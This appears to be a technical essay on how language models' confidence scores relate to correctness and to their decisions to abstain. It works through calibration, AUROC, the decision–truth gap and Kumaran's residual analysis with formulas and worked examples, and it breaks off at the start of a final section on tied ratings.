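# Does a language model's confidence predict when it abstains better than whether it is right?

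## Confidence, correctness and the choice to abstain

A language model generates text one small unit, or token, at a time. It can produce an answer to almost any question, including questions its training barely covered, and those answers often read as smoothly as correct ones. One remedy is selective answering, in which the model commits to some answers, which the user sees, and abstains on the other questions with a reply such as "I don't know".

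Choosing when to abstain requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, called a confidence score. Researchers usually judge this score by checking whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones. They less often check whether the answers the model gives score higher than the ones it withholds. A confidence score can do much better on one check than on the other.

### What makes an abstention worthwhile

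Selective answering is a case of selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formulation. A system has a predictor, which produces an answer to every question, and a selector, which outputs 1 to release the answer or 0 to hold it back. Coverage is the share of questions on which the selector outputs 1. Selective risk is the average loss on those questions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is one minus the accuracy when answering. In practice, most selectors release an answer only when its confidence score reaches a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, and it can be expected to improve accuracy when answering only if the score is related to correctness.

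If a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right abstains on 20 at random, it loses about 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. That leaves about 48 right out of 80, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is still about 60%. If it instead abstains on 16 questions it would get wrong and 4 it would get right, 56 of the remaining 80 are right, or 70%. Coverage is 80% in both cases.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the cost of a mistake. A scoring rule that treats mistakes and abstentions alike encourages guessing, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, because any chance of being right is better than none. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Committing to an answer that has probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

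$$p - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ the model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance. With $c = 9$, an example from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, it should answer only above 90%.

In the 100-question case with $c = 1$, answering everything scores 20 points, abstaining at random scores 16, and the selective policy scores 32. At this penalty, abstaining raises the score when it removes more wrong answers than right ones. A larger penalty can make abstaining worthwhile even if it removes more right answers than wrong ones.

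Some benchmarks now include such a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong guesses. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a live leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. This rate is hard to interpret without coverage, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

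### One question, three facts

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned factual questions from Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA benchmark into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has the options Linus Pauling, Michio Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

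Suppose that a model picks Sugeno, reports 70% confidence, and then abstains when it gets the chance. The 70% is its confidence score. The answer is correct because Sugeno won the award, and that was true before anyone built the model. The abstention is part of the model's behaviour, and Kumaran and colleagues call it a meta-decision, a decision about an earlier decision. An experimenter can change how often the model abstains by rewording the instructions, but this doesn't change which answer is correct.

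Correctness and abstention can therefore occur in any combination. Here the model withheld a right answer, which leaves the user worse off. If it had picked Tanaka, committing to it would have given the user a false answer, and abstaining would have prevented that.

Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they abstain. In the 2024 tests by Wei and colleagues, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, answered 8.6% and 8.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and o1-mini declined 28.5%. Of the questions they answered, GPT-4o-mini got 8.7% right and o1-mini got 11.3% right, so o1-mini's much higher abstention rate came with only a modest improvement in accuracy. These figures don't measure how well o1-mini chose which questions to decline, because its answers to those questions are unknown. To measure that, an experimenter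 has to get an answer to every question first and then let the model withhold it.

### Getting a confidence score out of a model

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Its reply is called verbal confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses a prompt that repeats the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, then asks for one of ten labels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covers a tenth of the probability scale and is scored as its midpoint, from 0.05 to 0.95. Another version of the prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 100.

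Studies ask models for their confidence in different ways. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared asking for the answer and the confidence in one round with asking for the confidence in a second round. They also asked models for several guesses with a probability for each.

Researchers can measure token-probability confidence without asking the model how confident it is. Before a model outputs its next token, it computes a number (a logit) for every token it could produce, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For the award question, the relevant tokens are the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to option 2 (Sugeno), 0.07 to Tanaka, 0.02 to Pauling and 0.01 to Golden Gate. These numbers are invented, but such lopsided distributions are common, and the top probability is usually too high. Plaut, Nguyen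 and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, examined 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and found clear overconfidence in most of them.

Researchers therefore rescale the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax, so that the confidence in the chosen option $\hat{y}$ becomes

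$$\operatorname{softmax}(\ell/T)_{\hat{y}},$$

where $\ell$ is the list of option logits (log-probabilities give the same result). A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Kumaran fitted $T$ on a separate set of questions for each model–dataset pair, meaning one model on one benchmark, so that confidence came as close as possible to observed accuracy. For models answering without written-out reasoning, the fitted values ran from 3.4 to 7.8. With $T = 4$, the 0.90 for Sugeno drops to about 0.45.

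Many commercial systems do not expose token probabilities, which is one reason verbal confidence has attracted so much interest. A third source, agreement across repeated samples, also needs only the model's text. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times, with some randomness in the output, and measured confidence as the frequency of the most common answer. Sampling takes a lot of compute, though, and with few samples the score is coarse, so eight samples can only give confidence in steps of one eighth. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates agreement alongside verbal confidence in models that write out their reasoning.

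### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. The first is calibration, which means that its values match observed frequencies, so answers with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

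Models' verbal confidence often matches their accuracy poorly. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) collected self-reported confidence from twelve models and found calibration errors between 49 and 84 percentage points on SimpleQA, mostly because the models gave high confidence to wrong answers. The errors were far smaller for the larger models on multiple-choice medical questions, so the problem depends a good deal on the task.

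Discrimination is the extent to which correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 0.85 would separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Conversely, Tian and colleagues note that a system guessing at random between two options, with 50% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated. But its scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

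Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence value itself, for instance to apply the break-even rule above. Wu and colleagues proved that if a user abstains when confidence is below a threshold, and every threshold is equally likely, the expected payoff is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. Discrimination matters when someone can choose the threshold from past results.

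The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is worse than the idea. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. Suppose that a model gives five answers. Three are correct, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

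| Correct answer | Against the wrong answer at 0.7 | Against the wrong answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher |
| 0.8 | higher | higher |
| 0.6 | lower | higher |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get the higher scores.

The one misordered pair matters for some cut-offs and not for others. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps two answers, both correct. A cut-off of 0.65 adds the wrong answer at 0.7 but excludes the correct one at 0.6, so only two of the three answers are correct. At 0.55, three of the four answers are correct, so accuracy and coverage are both higher than at 0.65. AUROC does not depend on any particular cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it does not measure how well a given abstention rule will work.

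Halving all five confidences lowers their average from 0.70 to 0.35. The model is still right 60% of the time, so calibration is much worse. AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the confidences doesn't change. Any other rescaling that preserves their order also leaves AUROC unchanged.

Temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, but only when there are three or more answer options, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-option example in which one question has higher confidence than another before scaling (0.576 to 0.512) and lower confidence afterwards (0.411 to 0.428). Such reversals affect very few questions, so the ranking can be treated as fixed for most purposes.

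One model can be much better calibrated than another without being better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions, Kumaran found a calibration error of 0.41 for GPT-4o's verbal labels and 0.09 for those of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. Their AUROCs for correctness were nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.60. Plaut and colleagues found a similar difference between the two measures using token probabilities. More accurate models had clearly higher AUROCs, but calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy.

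Verbal confidence also produces many ties. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, 292 of the 296 valid replies were 100, so nearly every pair was a tie and AUROC was 0.50. This way of asking failed to elicit usable information about the model's mistakes, but the model may still have had some.

AUROC also does not depend on the relative sizes of the two groups, so the AUROCs for correctness and abstention are on the same scale even if a model is right on 60% of questions and abstains on 10%. The AUROC for abstention uses the same count of pairs, with committed answers in place of correct ones and withheld answers in place of wrong ones. The decision–truth gap is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness.

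### Other reasons for not answering

Models also decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with doubt about the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer, the model has too little confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values. A request for help with a poisoning falls under the third. The model might well be highly confident in its answer and should still refuse, so its confidence would be a poor guide to the refusal.

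Research on unanswerable questions is more closely related. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers, where even a perfectly informed model should abstain. Testing whether confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness requires questions that have a correct answer, because otherwise a model's answers can't be marked right or wrong.

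In Kumaran's experiments on such questions, a language model's verbal confidence predicts when it abstains better than whether it is right in nearly every model–dataset pair, though it still carries some information about correctness. Token-probability confidence mostly predicts the two about equally well.

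## Why an accurate confidence score can still predict abstention better

A positive decision–truth gap means that, on the same answers, confidence separates those the model committed to from those it withheld better than it separates right from wrong. A model that decides whether to abstain by comparing an accurate confidence score with a cut-off also produces a positive gap. Kumaran acknowledges this, but earlier in the same paper takes the gap as a sign that the score measures something other than the chance of being right, arguing that a score which tracks correctness "should predict abstention only insofar as it predicts correctness".

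In the AUROC example, the three correct answers had confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones had 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.65. It then commits to the answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and withholds those at 0.6 and 0.5. Every committed answer has higher confidence than every withheld one, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is still 0.83, so there is a gap of 0.17 even though the model used its confidence sensibly.

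If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a strict cut-off, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It can't predict correctness as well, even when it is accurate, because three in ten answers with an accurate confidence of 70% will be wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is therefore one minus the correctness AUROC, and it is largest for the scores that predict correctness worst.

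In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) gave each of 100,000 simulated patients a risk score and drew the patient's outcome with exactly that probability, so the scores were accurate by construction. The AUROC was 0.83 when the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0.67 when they were bell-shaped, and 0.93 when they were bunched near 0 and 1. When van Dalen instead set the outcomes by a cut-off on the score, the AUROC was 1 for all three distributions. If the chance outcomes represent whether a model is correct and the cut-off outcomes represent whether it commits to an answer, accurate scores predict commitment better than correctness, with AUROC gaps of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.07 respectively.

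### The best a calibrated score can do

The correctness AUROC of a perfectly calibrated score depends only on how its values are spread. If we pick two answers at random and call the higher confidence $h$ and the lower one $l$, the chance that the higher-scored answer is right and the other wrong is $h(1-l)$, and the chance of the reverse is $l(1-h)$. The difference between these chances is $h(1-l) - l(1-h) = h-l$. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the chances are 0.32 and 0.12, which differ by 0.20.

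Averaged over all pairs, then, the advantage of the right order over the wrong one is $E|p-p'|$, the mean distance between the scores $p$ and $p'$ of two random answers. AUROC counts only pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. If $m$ is the mean score, which for a calibrated score is also the accuracy, a random pair is of this kind with probability $2m(1-m)$. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the advantage within the pairs that count, and AUROC is one half plus half of that:

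$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E|p-p'|}{4m(1-m)}.$$

The formula also follows from work on the Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score's Gini index for predicting an outcome depends on the scores only through how unequal they are. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, give AUROC as one half plus half the Gini index, so an index of 0.644 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.822.

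If scores are spread evenly over a range, the mean distance between two of them is a third of the width of the range. That makes some cases easy to work out:

| Calibrated scores spread evenly from | Mean score | Mean distance | Correctness AUROC | Gap with a strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

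van Dalen's simulation gives the same 0.72 for the range from 0.5 to 1. For the range from 0 to 1, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, derived the full curve whose area is the AUROC. It is $2\sqrt{t}-t$, where $t$ is the share of wrong answers above the cut-off, and its area is 5/6.

The confidence score in the last row is always within a percentage point of the model's chance of being right, but its AUROC for predicting correctness is only 0.58 because that chance is much the same on every question. If a benchmark's questions were all of middling difficulty, a model that used accurate confidence with a strict cut-off would therefore show a large gap between how well its confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness.

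A low AUROC can also come from a worse score, and we can't tell which has happened from the AUROC alone. Sadatsafavi and colleagues began with a calibrated score whose AUROC was 0.740. When they halved the spread of the variable behind the score, the score stayed calibrated and the AUROC fell to 0.641. When they instead kept the spread and weakened the variable's true relation to the outcome, the score became too extreme, and the AUROC again fell to 0.641. With a strict cut-off, either change would widen the gap from 0.26 to 0.36.

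Verbal confidence is rarely calibrated, but the formula still applies to overconfident scores as long as higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Wüthrich proved that replacing each score with the average outcome at that score always gives a calibrated score. For example, if a model reports 99% on answers that are right 80% of the time and 95% on answers that are right 60% of the time, the replacements are 80% and 60%. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

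Wüthrich also proved that, among calibrated scores based on the same information, the true probability given all of that information has the highest Gini index, and so the highest AUROC. A model whose confidence already equals this probability needs more information about the questions to rank its answers better.

### How the decision rule changes the gap

Instead of using a strict cut-off, a model might commit to most answers at 80% confidence and fewer at 60%. The formula still gives the abstention AUROC if we replace $p$ with the chance of committing and $m$ with the coverage, as long as the chance of committing never falls as confidence rises.

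Suppose a calibrated model commits with probability equal to its confidence, so it commits to 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence. Because it is calibrated, 70% of those answers are also right. The share it commits to equals the share that are right at every level of confidence, so the two AUROCs are equal however the scores are spread.

The table below compares five rules for when to abstain, given a calibrated confidence score spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under every rule, the score predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.83, and the model commits to half of its answers.

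| Chance of committing | Abstention AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 below a confidence of 0.5, 1 above it | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 between confidences of 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.96 | +0.13 |
| Equal to confidence | 0.83 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.25 to 0.75 over the whole range of confidence | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| One half at every confidence | 0.50 | −0.33 |

Kumaran notes that softer rules shrink the gap "toward zero", and they can also reverse it. If the chance of committing rises more slowly with confidence than the chance of being right does, confidence predicts abstention worse than it predicts correctness.

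Under the kind of rule that researchers fit to real models, an accurate confidence score can still predict abstention better than correctness. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic (S-shaped) function of confidence and question difficulty. The fit gives the confidence at which the model is equally likely to commit or abstain, and a "policy temperature", which is higher when the curve is shallower. (This is different from the temperature $T$ that rescales token probabilities.) If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model is equally likely to commit or abstain at 0.5, the gap is about +0.10 at a policy temperature of 0.1 and about −0.05 at 0.25. It is positive below a policy temperature of about 0.19 and negative above it.

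How often the model commits also affects the gap between the abstention AUROC and the correctness AUROC. Suppose calibrated scores lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and the model's chance of committing equals its confidence. Adding 0.15 to each chance raises coverage from 70% to 85%, while the chance of committing still rises with confidence at the same rate. The abstention AUROC goes from 0.58 to 0.63 and the correctness AUROC stays at 0.58, so the gap goes from zero to +0.05. The abstention AUROC changes because the higher coverage changes which answers end up in each group, and therefore the distribution of scores within each group. A change in group sizes alone would not affect it.

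A strict confidence cut-off can earn more than a softer rule while having a larger gap between how well confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness, so a gap of zero is not a good target either. When wrong answers carry a fixed penalty, the break-even rule is a strict cut-off, and no softer rule has a higher expected payoff. If accurate scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.5 earns an average of 25 points per 100 questions. A model that answers with probability equal to its confidence earns about 17. Both models answer 50% of the questions on average, but the first is right on 75% of those it answers and the second on 67%.

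### One decision, two gaps

Suppose verbal confidence has a positive gap and token-probability confidence has a gap of zero on the same answers and decisions. One might still argue that the difference must come from what the scores measure, since the decision rule is the same for both.

A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a model's token-probability confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its verbal confidence is the average of that score and a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it abstains whenever its verbal confidence is below 0.5. If an answer has a token-probability confidence of 0.7 and the random number is 0.2, the verbal confidence is 0.45 and the model abstains. It answers whenever the random number is 0.3 or more, which happens 70% of the time.

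The chance of committing therefore equals the token-probability confidence, and the gap for that score is zero. Anyone who measures only this score will see a soft rule, although the model applies a strict cut-off to its verbal confidence. Because of that cut-off, verbal confidence predicts abstention perfectly. Its correctness AUROC is only about 0.73, so its gap is +0.27. This gap appears even though verbal confidence is perfectly calibrated and, by construction, contains only evidence about correctness plus random error.

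This is a version of Kumaran's Account 1, in which verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer and the model abstains when that reading is too low. It reproduces the broad pattern in Kumaran's data, with positive gaps for verbal confidence and near-zero gaps for token probabilities, so the near-zero gaps are no more neutral than the positive ones. Kumaran accepts that the raw gap can't rule out this account, and therefore also tested the residual, the part of verbal confidence that token-probability confidence does not predict.

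The AUROCs of two scores may also not be fully comparable. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) take up the statistician David Hand's argument that AUROC amounts to an average loss over many possible penalties for error, with weights that depend on the scores being judged. They proved a similar result for the Gini index of numerical predictions in general, and warn that the index can mislead people who use it to choose between predictors. A difference of a few hundredths between the gaps of verbal and token-probability confidence could partly reflect these weights, which is a reason to also compare accuracy when answering, at a fixed coverage.

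### Three models and what separates them

Three hypothetical models are each right on half of the questions and commit to half of their answers. Their confidence scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first model has an accurate score and commits when the score is above 0.5. The second uses the same cut-off, but its score is unrelated to whether its answer is right. The third has an accurate score but abstains at random.

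| Model | Correctness AUROC | Abstention AUROC | Gap | Accuracy of committed answers | Accuracy of withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an accurate score | 0.83 | 1.00 | +0.17 | 75% | 25% |
| Uses a score unrelated to truth | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores an accurate score | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 50% | 50% |

The two AUROCs distinguish the three models when reported separately, but their difference does not do so reliably. An accurate score between 0.6 and 0.8 with a strict cut-off has a gap of +0.42, close to the +0.50 for a score that contains no information about truth. If the model with the uninformative score had a softer abstention rule that gave an abstention AUROC of 0.67, its gap would be +0.17, the same as for the model with the best use of accurate confidence.

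It also takes a fair number of questions to distinguish a correctness AUROC of 0.58 from one of 0.50. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the commonly used Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of about 0.06 with 100 questions and 0.02 with 1,000. A perfectly calibrated score on questions of similar difficulty could therefore easily look useless in a small test.

Comparing the accuracy of committed and withheld answers shows whether abstaining helps the user, but not why it fails when it doesn't. The figures are identical for the model that uses an uninformative score and the one that has an accurate score but doesn't use it. A developer can improve the second model by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to its score from outside, which raises its accuracy when answering from 50% to 75% at the same coverage. No cut-off will help the first model, because its score is unrelated to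 truth.

These figures don't show that the confidence score causes the model to abstain or answer. The abstention AUROC would also be 1 if the model first decided whether to answer and then reported a confidence to match. Testing for causation requires changing the confidence signal inside the model and checking whether its abstentions change too.

Real models can fit none of the three patterns because they hardly vary their decisions. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Five of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong, on each of five sets of tasks. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99%, even though its answers on four of the five sets were all correct. An abstention AUROC for either kind of model would be very imprecise, because so few answers were withdrawn or, in R1's case,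 kept. R1 also has no correctness AUROC on those four sets, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adds a rough measure of confidence, the model's bet on whether its answer is correct. R1 withdrew its answer but bet that it was right on 32.6% of all items. No other model did this on more than 0.6%. If the bets express R1's confidence, low confidence can't explain those withdrawals.

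## Whether stated confidence contains more than evidence of correctness

In Kumaran's experiments, a model answers a question, rates its confidence in a separate call, and later sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it. The rating usually predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness. Applying a strict cut-off to an accurate score would produce the same pattern, so Kumaran described two accounts of what goes into verbal confidence and looked for a result that would distinguish between them.

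Under the noisy-evidence account (Kumaran's Account 1), verbal confidence $V$ is the model's evidence that the answer is correct, $z_T$, plus random error $\varepsilon$. Under the added-component account (Account 2), the error is replaced by a component $z_D$ that is tied to the decision and unrelated to whether the answer is right:

$$V = z_T + \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = z_T + z_D.$$

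In both accounts, the model abstains when $V$ falls below a cut-off.

If a model's stated confidence is just a noisy measure of whether its answer is correct, a better way of asking for it might produce a good estimate. But if stated confidence also reflects how readily the model commits to an answer, a figure such as "90%" will still partly measure that readiness after the noise is reduced.

Neuroscientists debate how people and animals form confidence in their choices, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies this debate to language models. In first-order theories, confidence is read directly from the signal that produced the choice, so a model's verbal confidence would just restate its token probabilities. In second-order theories, a separate computation evaluates the choice using partly different signals, so it can catch a mistake after the choice is made. That computation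 could still assess only correctness, so a difference between verbal confidence and token probabilities is not enough to show that verbal confidence has a decision component.

### Subtracting the evidence

Nobody can observe $z_T$ directly. Kumaran used token-probability confidence in its place, because it predicted correctness better than either form of verbal confidence (labels or numbers) in all eight of the model–dataset pairs that Kumaran tested without written-out reasoning. The test then has three steps, carried out separately for each pair:

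1. Fit a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token-probability confidence.
2. Subtract the prediction from each answer's verbal confidence. What remains is the residual.
3. Compute the residual's AUROC for correctness and for abstention.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line predicts verbal confidence as 0.70 plus 0.20 times the token-probability confidence. An answer with a token-probability confidence of 0.5 has a predicted verbal confidence of 0.80. If the model reported 0.95, the residual is +0.15, and if it reported 0.65, the residual is −0.15. A positive residual means the model stated more confidence than the line predicts from its token probabilities.

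Kumaran expected the residual to predict neither abstention nor correctness if the noisy-evidence account is right, because it would contain only measurement noise. Under the added-component account, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. Kumaran also did the reverse subtraction, removing from token-probability confidence the part that a linear fit on verbal confidence predicts. The table gives the medians over the eight pairs, using the ten-label form of verbal confidence.

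| Residual | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, minus what token probabilities predict | 0.64 | 0.49 | +0.15 |
| Token-probability confidence, minus what verbal confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 | −0.06 |

(The paper's supplement gives 0.67 for the first figure, but its results for the individual pairs have a median of 0.64.)

The verbal residual predicted abstention in all eight pairs, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77. Its AUROCs for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. The verbal and token-probability residuals predicted abstention about equally well, and a test across the pairs found no reliable difference. The token-probability residual predicted correctness better in every pair.

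Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence has a component associated with commitment rather than correctness. Much of the argument depends on the values below 0.5. In four pairs, answers with a lower verbal residual were more likely to be withheld but also slightly more likely to be right. If the residual were only evidence of correctness that the token probabilities had missed, answers with a low residual should be withheld more often and wrong more often. Kumaran takes this reversal to rule out the strongest version of the noisy-evidence account.

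Token-probability confidence accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the verbal labels, though, so the residual left after subtracting it is mostly the original rating.

### Controls for correctness and difficulty

Kumaran also subtracted other quantities from verbal confidence and measured how much of its ability to predict abstention remained. The remaining share is (residual AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5). For example, if subtraction lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.65, half of the predictive ability remains.

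After subtracting whether the answer was right, the verbal labels kept between 75% and 102% of their power to predict abstention. This control is weak because it only separates right from wrong, so a near-certain answer and a lucky guess count the same if both are right. The subtraction therefore leaves in almost all the information about how likely each answer was to be right, and even a confidence score that accurately tracked that likelihood would keep much of its power.

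Subtracting token-probability confidence as well is a stronger control, and its effect varied widely. On SimpleQA, the confidence labels kept 92% of their power to predict abstention for Gemma 4 31B but 17% for GPT-4o, whose abstention AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.54. GPT-4o's labels therefore added little to its token probabilities as a predictor of when it abstained.

For SimpleQA, Kumaran added question difficulty as a third control, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly with the options in varying order. This changed the surviving share by less than two percentage points for the labels. The component is therefore not simply a response to questions that are hard for GPT-4o, though it could still be a response to questions that look hard. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from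 20 leading models and found that, on factual recall, the models largely shared one ranking of questions by difficulty and differed mainly in where they put the threshold. A shared impression of difficulty could affect both a model's rating and its decision without matching how often GPT-4o gets the question right.

In models that write out their reasoning, verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its predictive power under the same controls, across the seven pairs with token probabilities. This result adds less than it seems to, because token probabilities near the end of a long chain of reasoning are a poor measure of the evidence. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than they did in four of the seven pairs. On SuperGPQA-hard, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, verbal confidence from Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B kept 98% of its predictive power. But the model's token probabilities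 had a correctness AUROC of only 0.56 on that set, so controlling for them could remove little evidence of correctness.

### One misjudgement, used twice

The residual test has a problem that can be inferred from Kumaran's definitions of the accounts, though the paper doesn't make this argument. In both accounts the model abstains when $V$ is below a cut-off, and in the noisy-evidence account $V$ includes the error. An error that pushes $V$ above the cut-off makes the model commit, and one that pushes it below makes the model abstain. The error therefore predicts the decision, even though it is unrelated to correctness.

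Kumaran gives this explanation for why the residual predicts abstention under the added-component account, but it applies equally if the added term is noise. The equations for the two accounts differ only in whether the term added to the evidence is called $\varepsilon$ or $z_D$.

The earlier example shows how large the effect can be. In it, the model applies a cut-off to the average of its token-probability confidence and a random number. The fitted line predicts half of the token-probability confidence plus 0.25, so the residual depends only on the random number. When that number is 0.9, the model commits 90% of the time, and when it is 0.2, the model commits 20% of the time. The residual's AUROC is 0.83 for abstention and 0.50 for correctness. Kumaran attributes this pattern to a decision component, but the model in this example doesn't have one.

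If the random number affected only the report, and the model based its decision on token-probability confidence, the residual would have an AUROC of 0.50 for both outcomes. Kumaran's data rule this out, so some of what makes a model's verbal confidence differ from its token probabilities also affects its decision.

The same error could occur in two separate calls, although the word "noise" may suggest random slips that should not coincide. Kumaran ran the models without written-out reasoning at temperature 0, so they always chose the most probable next token. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deterministic model has no noise from one trial to the next, because the same input gives the same internal computation. The researchers obtained the equivalent of noise by changing irrelevant details of an image,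 such as where its elements were placed, while keeping the evidence for each answer the same. By the same reasoning, an error in judging an answer would be a fixed feature of that question and answer, and it could easily reappear when the model reads them again.

Suppose a model overestimates how likely answers containing familiar names are to be correct. It will report high confidence in those answers and commit to them rather than abstain, whether or not they are right. The mistaken estimate of correctness explains both behaviors without a separate readiness to commit.

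Not every mistaken belief would have this effect. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) notes that models learn from text containing errors, so a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal. Such a belief would probably raise the wrong answer's token probability as well as the stated confidence, so the subtraction would remove much of its effect. An error that remains after the subtraction must affect the later review more than it affected the original choice, as would happen if the second-order evaluation had flaws of its own.

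If a model's decision depended only on whether $V$ was above a cut-off, token probabilities would add nothing once $V$ was known. In the example, the reverse subtraction leaves a token-probability residual with an AUROC of 0.50 for abstention, but Kumaran's median was 0.63. Verbal confidence also falls well short of predicting real decisions perfectly. Under either account, then, the models are not simply applying a cut-off to the confidence they report. This may be because the report is rounded to ten labels while the decision uses the unrounded judgement. The decision may also draw separately on the original evidence.

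Stated confidence and the decision to abstain both seem to reflect, imperfectly, something inside the model. This could be a flawed judgement of correctness or a readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran and colleagues reached a similar view in their earlier work on SimpleQA, concluding that verbal and token-probability confidence both lose information from a richer internal representation. That conclusion fits both possibilities equally well.

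The distinction may not matter much to a user at first, because in either case part of the stated confidence doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is right. It matters more to a developer, because better information about the question could correct a misjudgement, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a tendency to stand by answers. Kumaran also accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without matching the truth well, and does not argue that verbal confidence is something else.

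### What tied ratings do to a residual

Kumaran's reversal, in which a higher residual goes with less accuracy, can also come from tied ratings. (This too is an analysis of the published figures, not a finding of the paper.)

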